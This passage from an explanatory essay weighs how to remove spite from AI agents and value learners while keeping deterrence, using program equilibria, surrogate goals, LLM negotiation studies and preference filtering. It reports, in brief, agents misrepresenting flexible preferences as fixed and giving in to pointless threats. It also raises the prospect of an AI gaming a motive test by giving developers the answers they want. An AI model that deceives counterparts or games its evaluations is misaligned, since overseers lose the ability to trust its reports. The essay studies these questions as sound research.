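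The alternative is an AI with a spite weight of zero that follows a rule, such as switching suppliers whenever one demands more than the signed price. The owner adopts the rule to deter such demands. Suppose that without it, 100 suppliers would each demand an extra £900, costing the shop £90,000. With the rule, each supplier who makes the demand anyway costs the shop £1,000, so the rule saves money if fewer than 90 of them do. If each would have demanded only £100, it saves money only if fewer than 10 do. In general, the rule saves money only if the share of people who ignore it is smaller than the demand divided by the cost of refusing, so a sensible rule allows small demands.

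In any one case, the rule-following AI and the vindictive one may do the same thing, but they differ in what they would have preferred to happen. The rule-following AI would gladly give up its rule for anything that prevented the demands with smaller losses, such as a penalty clause in the contract. Macé and colleagues think it fairly clear that developers should stop AIs from punishing people out of a wish to harm them, but they want AIs to remain able to punish as a deterrent.

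Like the tenant's threat to leave her flat, such a rule is hard to believe, because once the supplier has made his demand, refusing only costs the shop another £100. The AI has to refuse anyway, because committing to refuse was the best policy before he made the demand. Decision theorists call such a policy "updateless". Macé and colleagues say that developers might in principle want AIs to punish in this way, but that it may be difficult to train them to.

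### Making the rule believable

The owner can publish the rule and a record of the times the AI followed it. Breaking the rule once would save £100 but invite other suppliers to try the same thing. This works only if the shop has many dealings to protect and suppliers hear about them.

A contract can deter exploitation even if the shop and the supplier deal only once. Suppose the shop deposits £500 with a third party, who will give it to charity if the AI pays more than an agreed price. Paying the supplier would then cost £1,400 and replacing him would cost £1,000, so even an AI that only minimises costs will refuse. The supplier has to know about the deposit before he makes his demand, and the third party must be unwilling to give the money back.

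The owner can also remove the AI's authority to pay more than the contract price. A supplier then gains nothing by pressing the AI for more, because it cannot agree. But it also cannot agree when the supplier has a good reason to ask, such as a flood that destroyed his warehouse.

A machine also has an option that people lack, which is to let the other side read its code.

### Programs that read each other

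Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. A program could cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the programs then differ and the other one defects too. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. The threat to defect is written into the code, so it can deter exploitation without either player wanting the other to lose.

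*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces this program back to work from the 1980s and calls it brittle, because both players must submit identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs, the two programs defect against each other.

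Later programs respond to what the other program would do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate with differently written ones but never with a program that defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler program, which cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until the 5% case comes up, after 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate. However, the program also cooperates 5% of the time with one that always defects. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

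All these designs require each side to read the other's code, know that this code is what will run, and work out what it will do. Predicting what a language model will do is hard because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. It is easier to predict what a short program that limits the model will do, such as one that blocks payments above the contract price.

Readable code does not guarantee good terms either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore each other's code. If the supplier's program always demands £900 and the shop's always pays, neither side can do better by changing its own program alone. The shop's rule helps only if the supplier's program responds to it.

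Two sides that have committed to incompatible demands can still avoid some of the damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies changes to programs that leave every player at least as well off as before, whatever the original programs were. For example, the shop and the supplier could each add a clause under which, if their programs were heading for a breakdown, the supplier would keep the contract but deliver at £1,500 below the agreed price. He would make £500 instead of nothing, and the shop would avoid the cost of replacing him. He would still be £1,500 worse off than if he had kept his word. He would prefer a smaller discount, but that would deter him less.

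### Redirecting threats to something harmless

An AI that acts for people will also receive threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal by instructing it to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses her demand and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

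Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in sales and his agent refuses 40% of threats. If Alice carries out every threat that the agent refuses, Bob loses an average of $200 per threat. A surrogate goal reduces this loss to zero, but the agent still gives in to the other 60%, so Bob is as easy to exploit as before.

The surrogate threat must cost Alice as much as the original one. The agent must also be equally likely to give in to both, and Alice must believe this. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless surrogate threat. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but if Alice has never heard of the surrogate goal, she will meet more refusals and run more advertisements.

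This is harder if Alice is spiteful. If her spite weight is 0.1, she values Bob's $500 loss at $50, so the advertisements cost her only $50 on balance, while burning the money costs her $100. She will therefore keep threatening to advertise. Bob's agent could take a threat to burn $50 just as seriously as a threat to advertise, but it would have to know how spiteful she is to choose that figure.

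Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat surrogate threats the same way as ordinary ones. They used 101 scenarios and models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Just describing the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. Further training on examples worked slightly better than this in a test with GPT-3.5, but it had more side effects. In situations where somebody might burn money without threatening anyone, it changed the model's choices by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% for the three-step method.

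The experiment did not test whether anyone would switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. Before Oesterheld and colleagues added instructions against it, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, at about the same rate as to real ones. An AI with that weakness would be easy to exploit however spiteful it was.

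### Could making AIs less spiteful backfire?

Macé and colleagues accept that an AI which shares human values might get worse deals from competitors who see it as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because other agents may not react much to how spiteful the AI is. These agents may know little about what shaped its preferences, or they may already have committed to their demands. If a supplier is going to demand £900 from everybody, removing spite from the shop's AI won't make him demand more, and keeping it only makes the negotiation break down.

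They also think that work against spite will matter most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. Making such an AI easier to exploit does not harm people who were depending on it to represent them. This reasoning does not apply to a value learner that works as intended, since its users do depend on it.

The argument from ignorance is stronger, but it weakens if developers announce that they filter out spite or let others inspect their systems. But openness also makes it easier to show others that an AI follows a rule. A supplier who can see that the shop's AI has no spite can probably also see that it has no authority to pay him. The AI is most exposed to exploitation if people know it lacks spite and its owner hasn't given it another deterrent.

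Any harm from removing spite has to be weighed against the conflicts that spite causes. Macé and colleagues argue that conflicts happen because each side takes risks without knowing how far the other will go. Spite makes such risks more attractive, as in the earlier lawsuit example. Suppose two AIs can split £100 equally. One considers demanding £70, knowing that if the other refuses, each will get none of the £100 and lose £20. Without spite, it should make the demand only if the chance of refusal is below 22%. With a spite weight of 0.5, that threshold rises to 46%. Spite might also stop AIs that serve people from forming alliances against those that do not. A spiteful goal may also be hard to remove, unlike a rule, which an owner can repeal if it works badly.

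### Do accommodating agents get worse terms?

The experiments on AI negotiators mostly vary how warm, firm or angry an agent is, which is only loosely related to whether it would accept a loss to retaliate. But they give some idea of how much an agent loses by yielding.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini and bargained with one another about 120,000 times. Warm agents reached more deals. They also earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues, where an agent can concede on one issue to gain on another. But in the deals they reached, warm agents earned fewer points than colder agents, while dominant agents earned more.

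This does not prove that warm agents got worse terms from the same partners. If a cold agent makes two deals worth 10 points each and rejects a third, it averages 10 points per deal. A warm agent that makes the same two deals and also accepts the third for 4 points averages only 8, although it earns 24 points in total instead of 20. An agent could also make a good impression while bargaining hard. The best agent overall, which planned carefully before negotiating, ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

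Firmness seems to help more consistently. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight newer models in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. Agents that opened with more demanding offers tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match), and those that conceded in smaller steps earned slightly more (0.18). Agents sometimes told the other side that a flexible preference was fixed, but this was almost unrelated to their earnings (0.08). That fits the theory of commitment, because anyone can claim to be unable to concede.

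Hostile agents do less well. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers instructed to be angry won almost three times as steep concessions from sellers as happy buyers did, but hardly ever closed a deal. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that disagreeable agents based on GPT-4o revised their opening offers in 90% of runs but accepted a deal in only 1%. These agents were playing exaggerated characters, though, and an agent that used anger to win a concession and then took the deal might do very well.

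Other evidence suggests that ability matters more than temperament. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from higher asking prices, and the remaining difference was not significant. A stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than a weaker one and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a median price of $12. But these were colleagues trading spare possessions, so there was probably little exploitation to deter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) and *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also find that more capable models get better deals.

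The clearest sign that AI agents give too much away comes from Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026. Its buyers closed nearly every deal but left almost all the gains to the seller. GPT-4.1 hardly bargained. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually bargained diligently and still did badly, so willingness to yield cannot be the whole explanation. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which also did badly as a buyer. The seller always opened with a price above the buyer's maximum, which may have mattered more than either model's disposition.

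Research on people is no more conclusive. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, treat the best mix of warmth and dominance as an open question. They cite one study in which a warm style led to worse results in bargaining over a fixed amount, and another in which displays of positive emotion won concessions. In a third, anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives, which makes sense because a threat to walk away means little to someone who can easily find another partner.

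An agent that yields too easily therefore costs its user money, but its developers can correct much of this with better preparation, firmer opening offers and fixed limits. Removing vindictiveness hurts the user further only if the other side can tell that it is gone, has not already committed to a demand, and would lose more from a breakdown than from settling for less. The AI must also have no other way to commit itself, as could happen when two agents meet once, cannot inspect each other's code, and bargain over something no court will enforce. But then the other side would also find it hard to tell whether the AI was vindictive.

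### Telling a rule from a grudge

Developers who want to remove spite but keep deterrence need a test that distinguishes the two, which Macé and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. A single act of retaliation is not enough to tell them apart. The experiment by Crockett and colleagues, in which some punishment was secret, suggests looking at what an AI does when nobody will find out. That test works less well for a machine with readable code. If the code shows that the AI never punishes in secret, exploiters will keep their offences secret too. A rule adopted purely for its effects may therefore require secret punishment, which a vindictive AI would also choose.

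Letting the AI choose between rules before anyone has done anything wrong may be more informative. Suppose fines of £1,500 and £5,000 would both stop suppliers from making the £900 demand. If some accusations are mistaken, the larger fine does more harm to innocent suppliers without deterring anyone else. An AI that cares only about effects should choose the smaller fine. It should also prefer a contract that prevents the demand to one that permits it and punishes it afterwards.

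A retributive AI might also choose the smaller fine, because it fits the offence better. Changing the chance of getting caught can distinguish retribution from deterrence. If the shop detects only one offence in three, a fine has to exceed £2,700 to deter a supplier who gains £900. An AI concerned with deterrence should raise the fine, whereas one concerned with what the supplier deserves has no reason to. But an AI that understands the purpose of the test could give the answer its developers want, so they would also need a way to examine the reasoning behind its choice.

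Even a reliable test of the AI's motive would not show whether its punishment was justified. The supplier may have asked for £900 because he knew the shop was desperate, or because the price of his materials had risen by £900 since he signed. An AI with no ill will could follow its rule perfectly and still ruin a supplier who had only asked for help with higher costs.

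## Where could a filter be applied, and who should decide what it removes?

Designers can act against spite at four points: when they choose the training data and the people who rate a system's answers, when they correct what it has learned about preferences, when they decide how much weight each person's preferences get, and when they limit what it will do. The last is the easiest to defend, because it depends least on anyone's motives and people can see and dispute a refusal. But limiting what the system does leaves open which satisfactions count as welfare, and designers have no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

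### Choosing the data and the raters

Developers usually train language models with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask raters to compare pairs of answers, train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Spite can enter through the text the language model learns from or through the raters' choices.

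The philosopher Iason Gabriel asks in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* whether a machine that learns values from large datasets should learn from everyone or leave out people who are clearly unethical. He thinks we cannot settle this from the data, because what people do never establishes what they ought to do. Deciding whom to leave out therefore requires a moral judgement.

That judgement also requires a way to recognise spite, and when spite is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest judgements than spiteful ones. Suppose raters make 1,000 judgements, 50 of them out of spite, and a detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 45 of the 50 spiteful judgements, but also 95 of the 950 others, so only about 32% of the 140 flagged judgements are spiteful. If designers delete all 140, they remove nearly all the spite, but also about two honest judgements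 for every spiteful one.

The result depends heavily on how common spite is. The 5% figure is a rough estimate of how many people pay to hurt strangers, not of how many ratings are spiteful. The table shows the results for the same detector at other rates of spite.

| Spiteful judgements per 1,000 | Judgements flagged | Share of flagged judgements that are spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 8% |
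| 50 | 140 | 32% |
| 150 | 220 | 61% |
| 300 | 340 | 79% |

Even 90% accuracy may be optimistic. The best tests for spite change how much a person must give up to harm someone, or what the target will find out, and nobody can change either for a rating that has already been given.

The 95 mistakes probably wouldn't be random, so designers couldn't replace the lost judgements just by hiring more raters. An anger detector will tend to flag people who have been cheated and want the cheat punished, and a system trained on the remaining judgements may predict that people hardly mind being cheated.

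Excluding whole people is worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters normally judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for themselves. A man who would pay to ruin a stranger may still recognise a threatening letter. Suppose spite affects one in ten of a spiteful rater's judgements, and designers use the same detector on 1,000 raters, 50 of them spiteful. If each rater has made 100 judgements, excluding the 140 people it flags removes 14,000 judgements, of which 450, or about 3%, are spiteful.

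Deleting malice from the training text may also leave a system unable to realise why a jealous man wants his former girlfriend's new address. Keeping examples of malice and labelling them would often be better. Clean data also wouldn't prevent the kind of spite that Macé and colleagues expect agents to acquire by competing with one another.

### Correcting the learned preferences

If a value learner explicitly estimates someone's spite weight, designers can set that weight to zero before the machine acts. Gabriel describes using a similar "corrective lens or filter" to reach the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. He notes that a machine that does this no longer simply follows what it observes.

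This kind of correction requires more information about motives than any other filter. It has to distinguish ill will from revenge, rivalry, a demand for fair treatment and plain error, and behaviour alone isn't enough to tell them apart. A mistake here distorts the machine's estimate of what a person wants, and every later decision made for that person relies on that estimate.

Reward models raise a more basic problem because they have no separate weight for spite that could be set to zero. A reward model gives each answer a single number. If a rater liked a reply partly because it was cruel, the cruelty has raised that number along with everything else he liked about the reply.

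Some researchers train separate models for separate values and combine their scores, with weights that depend on the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this as a partial solution for systems that work across many contexts. A developer could use it against spite by scoring how well an answer pleases the user and, separately, how it affects anyone else, without having to work out why the user prefers one answer to another. For example, if a woman wants a message to her sister-in-law, a cruel draft might get 9 points for pleasing her and 2 for its effect on the sister-in-law, while a firm but civil draft gets 7 and 6. With equal weights, the civil draft wins by 13 to 11.

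However, the 9 points may still include her enjoyment of the other woman's distress, which the second score offsets but doesn't remove. If she enjoyed the cruelty enough to give that draft 14 points, she would get it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that ratings collected in one context are unlikely to generalise to others. A model that has learned to avoid cruelty in family messages may still use it when negotiating the sale of a house.

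### Weighting people's preferences

When developers train one model on many people's ratings, they combine those people's preferences, whether or not they think of it that way. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers have shown that the standard method is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns points for its place in each voter's ranking. The rule reflects the order of people's preferences but not their strength.

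With only two answers, a Borda count is the same as majority rule. Suppose nine of ten raters slightly prefer an answer with a joke about a minority, and the tenth, who belongs to the minority, finds it humiliating. The answer with the joke wins nine to one. This can happen without any spite, because raters who don't notice the insult would vote the same way, and a spite detector would not flag their votes.

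Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who would bear the harm, for example by choosing raters from among them. When people seriously disagree, developers might even follow the person who objects most strongly. Some people could hold a veto, as copyright holders might over an AI that reproduces their stories.

These methods require information about whom a decision affects, but not about anybody's motives. Their weakness is that spiteful people can object too. A bigot may mind seeing a mixed-race couple in an advertisement much more than the couple would mind being left out of it, and he would then get his way if the strongest objection always won. Copyright holders can appeal to respect for what they own, but the bigot has no comparable claim over the couple. So developers who avoid judging motives at this point must still judge which complaints entitle someone to a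 veto.

Instead of filtering out only malice, designers could follow Dworkin or Ng and count only how each person's own life goes. This requires less guesswork about motives, but it also ignores people's kind wishes for others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a practical rule for combining preferences, which people can choose for its results, from a definition of what is right. This distinction could reduce the disagreement, because someone who agrees with Smart that a sadist's pleasure is good in itself could still support a rule that ignores it. He might think that no machine can measure such pleasure reliably, or that counting it would encourage people to exaggerate their hatreds.

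### Limiting what the system will do

Limits on action correspond to Goodin's output filters. Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish limits of this kind.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but will not break the safety codes that protect other people. For most requests, the model is supposed to weigh the possible harm against the benefits. The factors include how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and whether the model would cause it directly or help someone else cause it.

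A short list of hard constraints applies whatever the user says. It covers help with weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure, illegitimate seizures of extreme power, sexual material involving children and a few similar cases. Ordinary spite almost never reaches that level, so the model has to use judgement with a vindictive neighbour. The constraints also restrict only the model's own actions, so it must not help with an attack but is not required to prevent attacks by any available means.

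OpenAI's rules also begin with the gravest harms. The red-line principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models for violence such as torture and genocide, persecution, mass surveillance or targeted exclusion. Below that level, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others. OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about the model's limits, not harm to third parties.

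These rules can take motives into account when a user reveals them. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it. That refusal is obviously right, but someone with the same plan who didn't mention it would get the instructions.

When users don't reveal their motives, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to report a neighbour's building work to the council, and 50 only want to make trouble. If the answer benefits each of the other 950 by 1 unit, and each malicious report harms a neighbour by h units, answering does more good than harm as long as h is below 19. The model needs to estimate how common malice is, but doesn't have to identify which users are malicious.

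This calculation leaves out whatever the 50 troublemakers gain. If each of them gets 1 unit of satisfaction from the report and that satisfaction counts, the threshold rises from 19 to 20. The difference is small here, but somebody has to decide whether the satisfaction counts, and limits on the model's actions don't settle that. Anthropic lists an action's "emotional or psychological value" among the benefits the model should consider, but doesn't say whether that includes a user's delight in a rival's embarrassment.

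The gap is more obvious when every option is permissible, as when the town chooses a site for its rubbish dump. No sensible safety rule forbids either site, but an AI that counted the satisfaction of the people who dislike the minority would put the dump next to the minority district.

### Should designers choose among values?

Gabriel gives several reasons not to build AI that simply follows the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. Some preferences are malicious, some harm the people who hold them, and people who have lived with deprivation often learn to want too little. He proposes that AI follow moral principles instead, and he looks for a fair way to choose them. He does not think designers should look for the true moral theory and build it into AI, because even if they found it, they could not prove it to everyone else and would end up imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

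One of his options is to rely on principles that people already share for different religious or philosophical reasons, such as human rights. Such principles would support limits on violent malice, because most traditions accept that people need some protection from physical attack. They give much less guidance about envy or the wish to see a criminal suffer. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so designers would have to work out what those rights require of a machine.

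Another option is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. What they would choose about malice depends on how they treat risk. Harsanyi's rational chooser would allow the flogging because he maximises his average prospects, while someone who cared most about the worst position he might end up in would refuse. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil might favour principles that protect the worst off, which would rule out the flogging, but a defender of simple addition would disagree.

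His third option, combining individual views through some form of voting, brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because some of the voters are malicious.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many systems rather than a single machine that satisfies humanity's combined preferences. Each system would follow norms that the people affected have negotiated for its role, much as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. A good assistant, for example, might try to talk an angry user out of something he would regret, and refuse if he asked it to hurt someone. This approach deals with much everyday spite without a theory of welfare. The rules can also differ by job, so a chess program can try to beat its opponent while a divorce mediator stays neutral.

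Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept disagreement where a system hardly affects outsiders, since each group can then run its own. Spite never fits this case, because it always has a target. In some roles, such as that of an AI that chooses the site of a rubbish dump, the job is to balance people's preferences, so the negotiators would have to decide which preferences count. The people who dislike the minority would be among those negotiators. To stop them from outvoting the minority, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a standard should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. The minority could surely reject "the others would enjoy it" as a ground. But deciding what is reasonable is itself a moral judgment, and it excludes malice only for people who already agree that malice is a bad reason.

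In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that negotiation is too weak, because a fair procedure may simply endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. They would align AI to what people aspire to. People say they want honesty, for example, but reward agreement when they rate answers. Similarly, an angry man might pick the more vicious of two replies and still not want a vicious machine. Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that no preference can override, which requires the system to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Above that floor, the system should adapt to local customs and genuine differences in values, such as how much to rely on family in old age.

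But the floor would still allow a lot of spite, because Kazeev and Phan measure competence by how well the system achieves the user's own goal. If a man wants to humiliate his brother at a wedding with true stories that are legal to tell, a competent, accurate, honest and lawful assistant would help him choose the most painful one. They accept that other safety limits should still block outputs that are lawful but harmful, but the floor doesn't supply those limits.

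Defenders of pluralism want AI to represent the variety of values that people hold. Kazeev and Phan summarise a framework by Sorensen and colleagues that describes three ways to do this. A system can set out the range of reasonable views, let users steer it towards a particular outlook, or match the distribution of opinion in a population. The last would be an odd way to handle malice, because if one person in twenty would advise a friend to take revenge, the system would give that advice one time in twenty.

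Pluralists object that designers who overrule people's values lack democratic authority, and that a supposedly universal minimum standard reflects the Western culture of those who wrote it. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that "the public's preferences" usually means those of whichever raters a company could afford. They also say that accuracy and competence can be checked against something other than opinion, such as whether a prediction comes true.

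This last reply is reasonable when the concern is accuracy, but it doesn't help with malice. No measurement could show that people's pleasure in seeing the dump go next to a minority should count for nothing. Designers who exclude that pleasure rely on a moral premise like Harsanyi's, and they should defend it as a moral premise. The practical disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralists also accept limits, including the exclusion of hateful answers. The remaining dispute is over who sets the limits and how openly.

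### When a filter falls harder on some societies

A filter can remove more from one society than from another because people there hold more of the views it targets, or because it misclassifies their views more often. These two causes call for different responses.

Kazeev and Phan give many examples of widely held views that their approach would override. About 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be brought up properly, and in some countries most adults do. Majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. There are examples in rich countries too, as 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

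A filter on malice would leave many of these views in place. Most parents who smack their children presumably believe it does them good, and a person who pays a bribe does so to get a service, not to harm anyone. A filter based on motives would therefore often affect particular societies less than one based on harm, but it would also protect fewer victims.

If a society does contain more malice, removing more of it is not unfair for that reason alone, because the targets of the malice usually live in the same society. A family whose neighbours want them gone because of their caste has more to gain from the filter than anyone abroad, so it would be strange to call the filter a burden on their whole society.

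Removing honest judgements by mistake is harder to excuse. Suppose raters in two countries each supply 1,000 judgements, 50 of them spiteful, and the detector catches 45 of the 50 in each country. In the designers' own country, it also wrongly flags 10% of the honest judgements, as before. In the other, people often criticise anyone who shows off, and the detector misclassifies this as spite, so it wrongly flags 30%. In total, it removes 140 judgements from the first country and 330 from the second. The second country now supplies 670 of the remaining 1,530 judgements, so its share has fallen from a half to 44%.

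Designers could restore the balance by giving each of the 670 more weight, but the people who dislike showing off would still be missing, and their share of the weight would go to others from their country.

Experiments on antisocial punishment offer little help in measuring such errors, because their results conflict on how much societies differ. None of the sixteen cities was in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. To learn how often a detector misjudges Nigerians or Peruvians, a designer would need new evidence, preferably from researchers who know what a given insult means in those countries.

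### Deliberation, appeal and disclosure

Most people affected by a filter currently have no say in it. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, which found that companies had written the largest share and that Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about a "tyranny of creator values" if one group controls a very powerful system.

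Public deliberation is one remedy, and it is more practical than it may seem because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, people can debate principles without settling every detail of how developers train a system. They cite projects that have aligned language models with norms drawn from groups of people. Such a group could decide, for example, whether a planner should ignore the wish to see a criminal suffer. But it shouldn't decide by majority vote whether to count the majority's dislike of a minority. A body that the majority can't easily overrule should decide that, as constitutional courts do with similar questions about laws.

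An outside standard would also help, because critics could argue from a text that Anthropic did not write and cannot change. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues recommend that the company cite the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, and other human rights law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, complains that Anthropic expects to revise its own constitution but doesn't say who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

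Appeals would undo many of a detector's mistakes. Suppose reviewers reconsider the 140 flagged judgements, ask the raters for their reasons, and are also right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the detector's, they confirm about 40 of the 45 spiteful judgements and wrongly uphold about 10 of the 95 others. The share of removed judgements that are spiteful rises from 32% to 81%, though a few more spiteful ones stay in the data. The gain disappears if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the detector, so they should include people who know the rater's community.

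People can appeal against a filter only if they know about it. A user whose request an AI refuses sees the refusal and can explain himself or complain. If a planner quietly discounts someone's preferences, he sees only that the new road runs past his house. Whoever filters data, learned preferences or weights should therefore have a duty to notify the people affected, which is mostly unnecessary for limits on action. A man told that his feelings about his brother had been disregarded would not welcome the news, but he could at least reply that his brother owes him money.

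Publishing the rules lets outsiders check whether systems follow them. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a set of tests that OpenAI released to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models from outside the company. Its program splits a developer's rules into separate statements, writes prompts to test each one, and uses AI models, including the developer's own, to judge the answers. If a company's own model judges that an answer breaks a rule, the company can't easily attribute the result to a biased judge. But if the judge approves the answer, both models may be making the same mistake. Neither OpenAI's tests nor SpecEval's can show that a rule is fair.

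Disclosure also carries risks. Malicious users can learn from a published rule which reasons to leave out, and, as in bargaining, announcing that an AI lacks spite may encourage people to take advantage of it. Most of this risk comes from publishing how the detector works, so developers could keep that confidential and still say what they filter and why. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish numbered versions of their rules with reasons, test the results across cultures, and let affected communities challenge them. Developers could also report how many judgements they removed from each country and how many they restored on appeal. People without access to the system could then see a gap like the one between 140 and 330 and ask whether it came from more malice or more mistakes.
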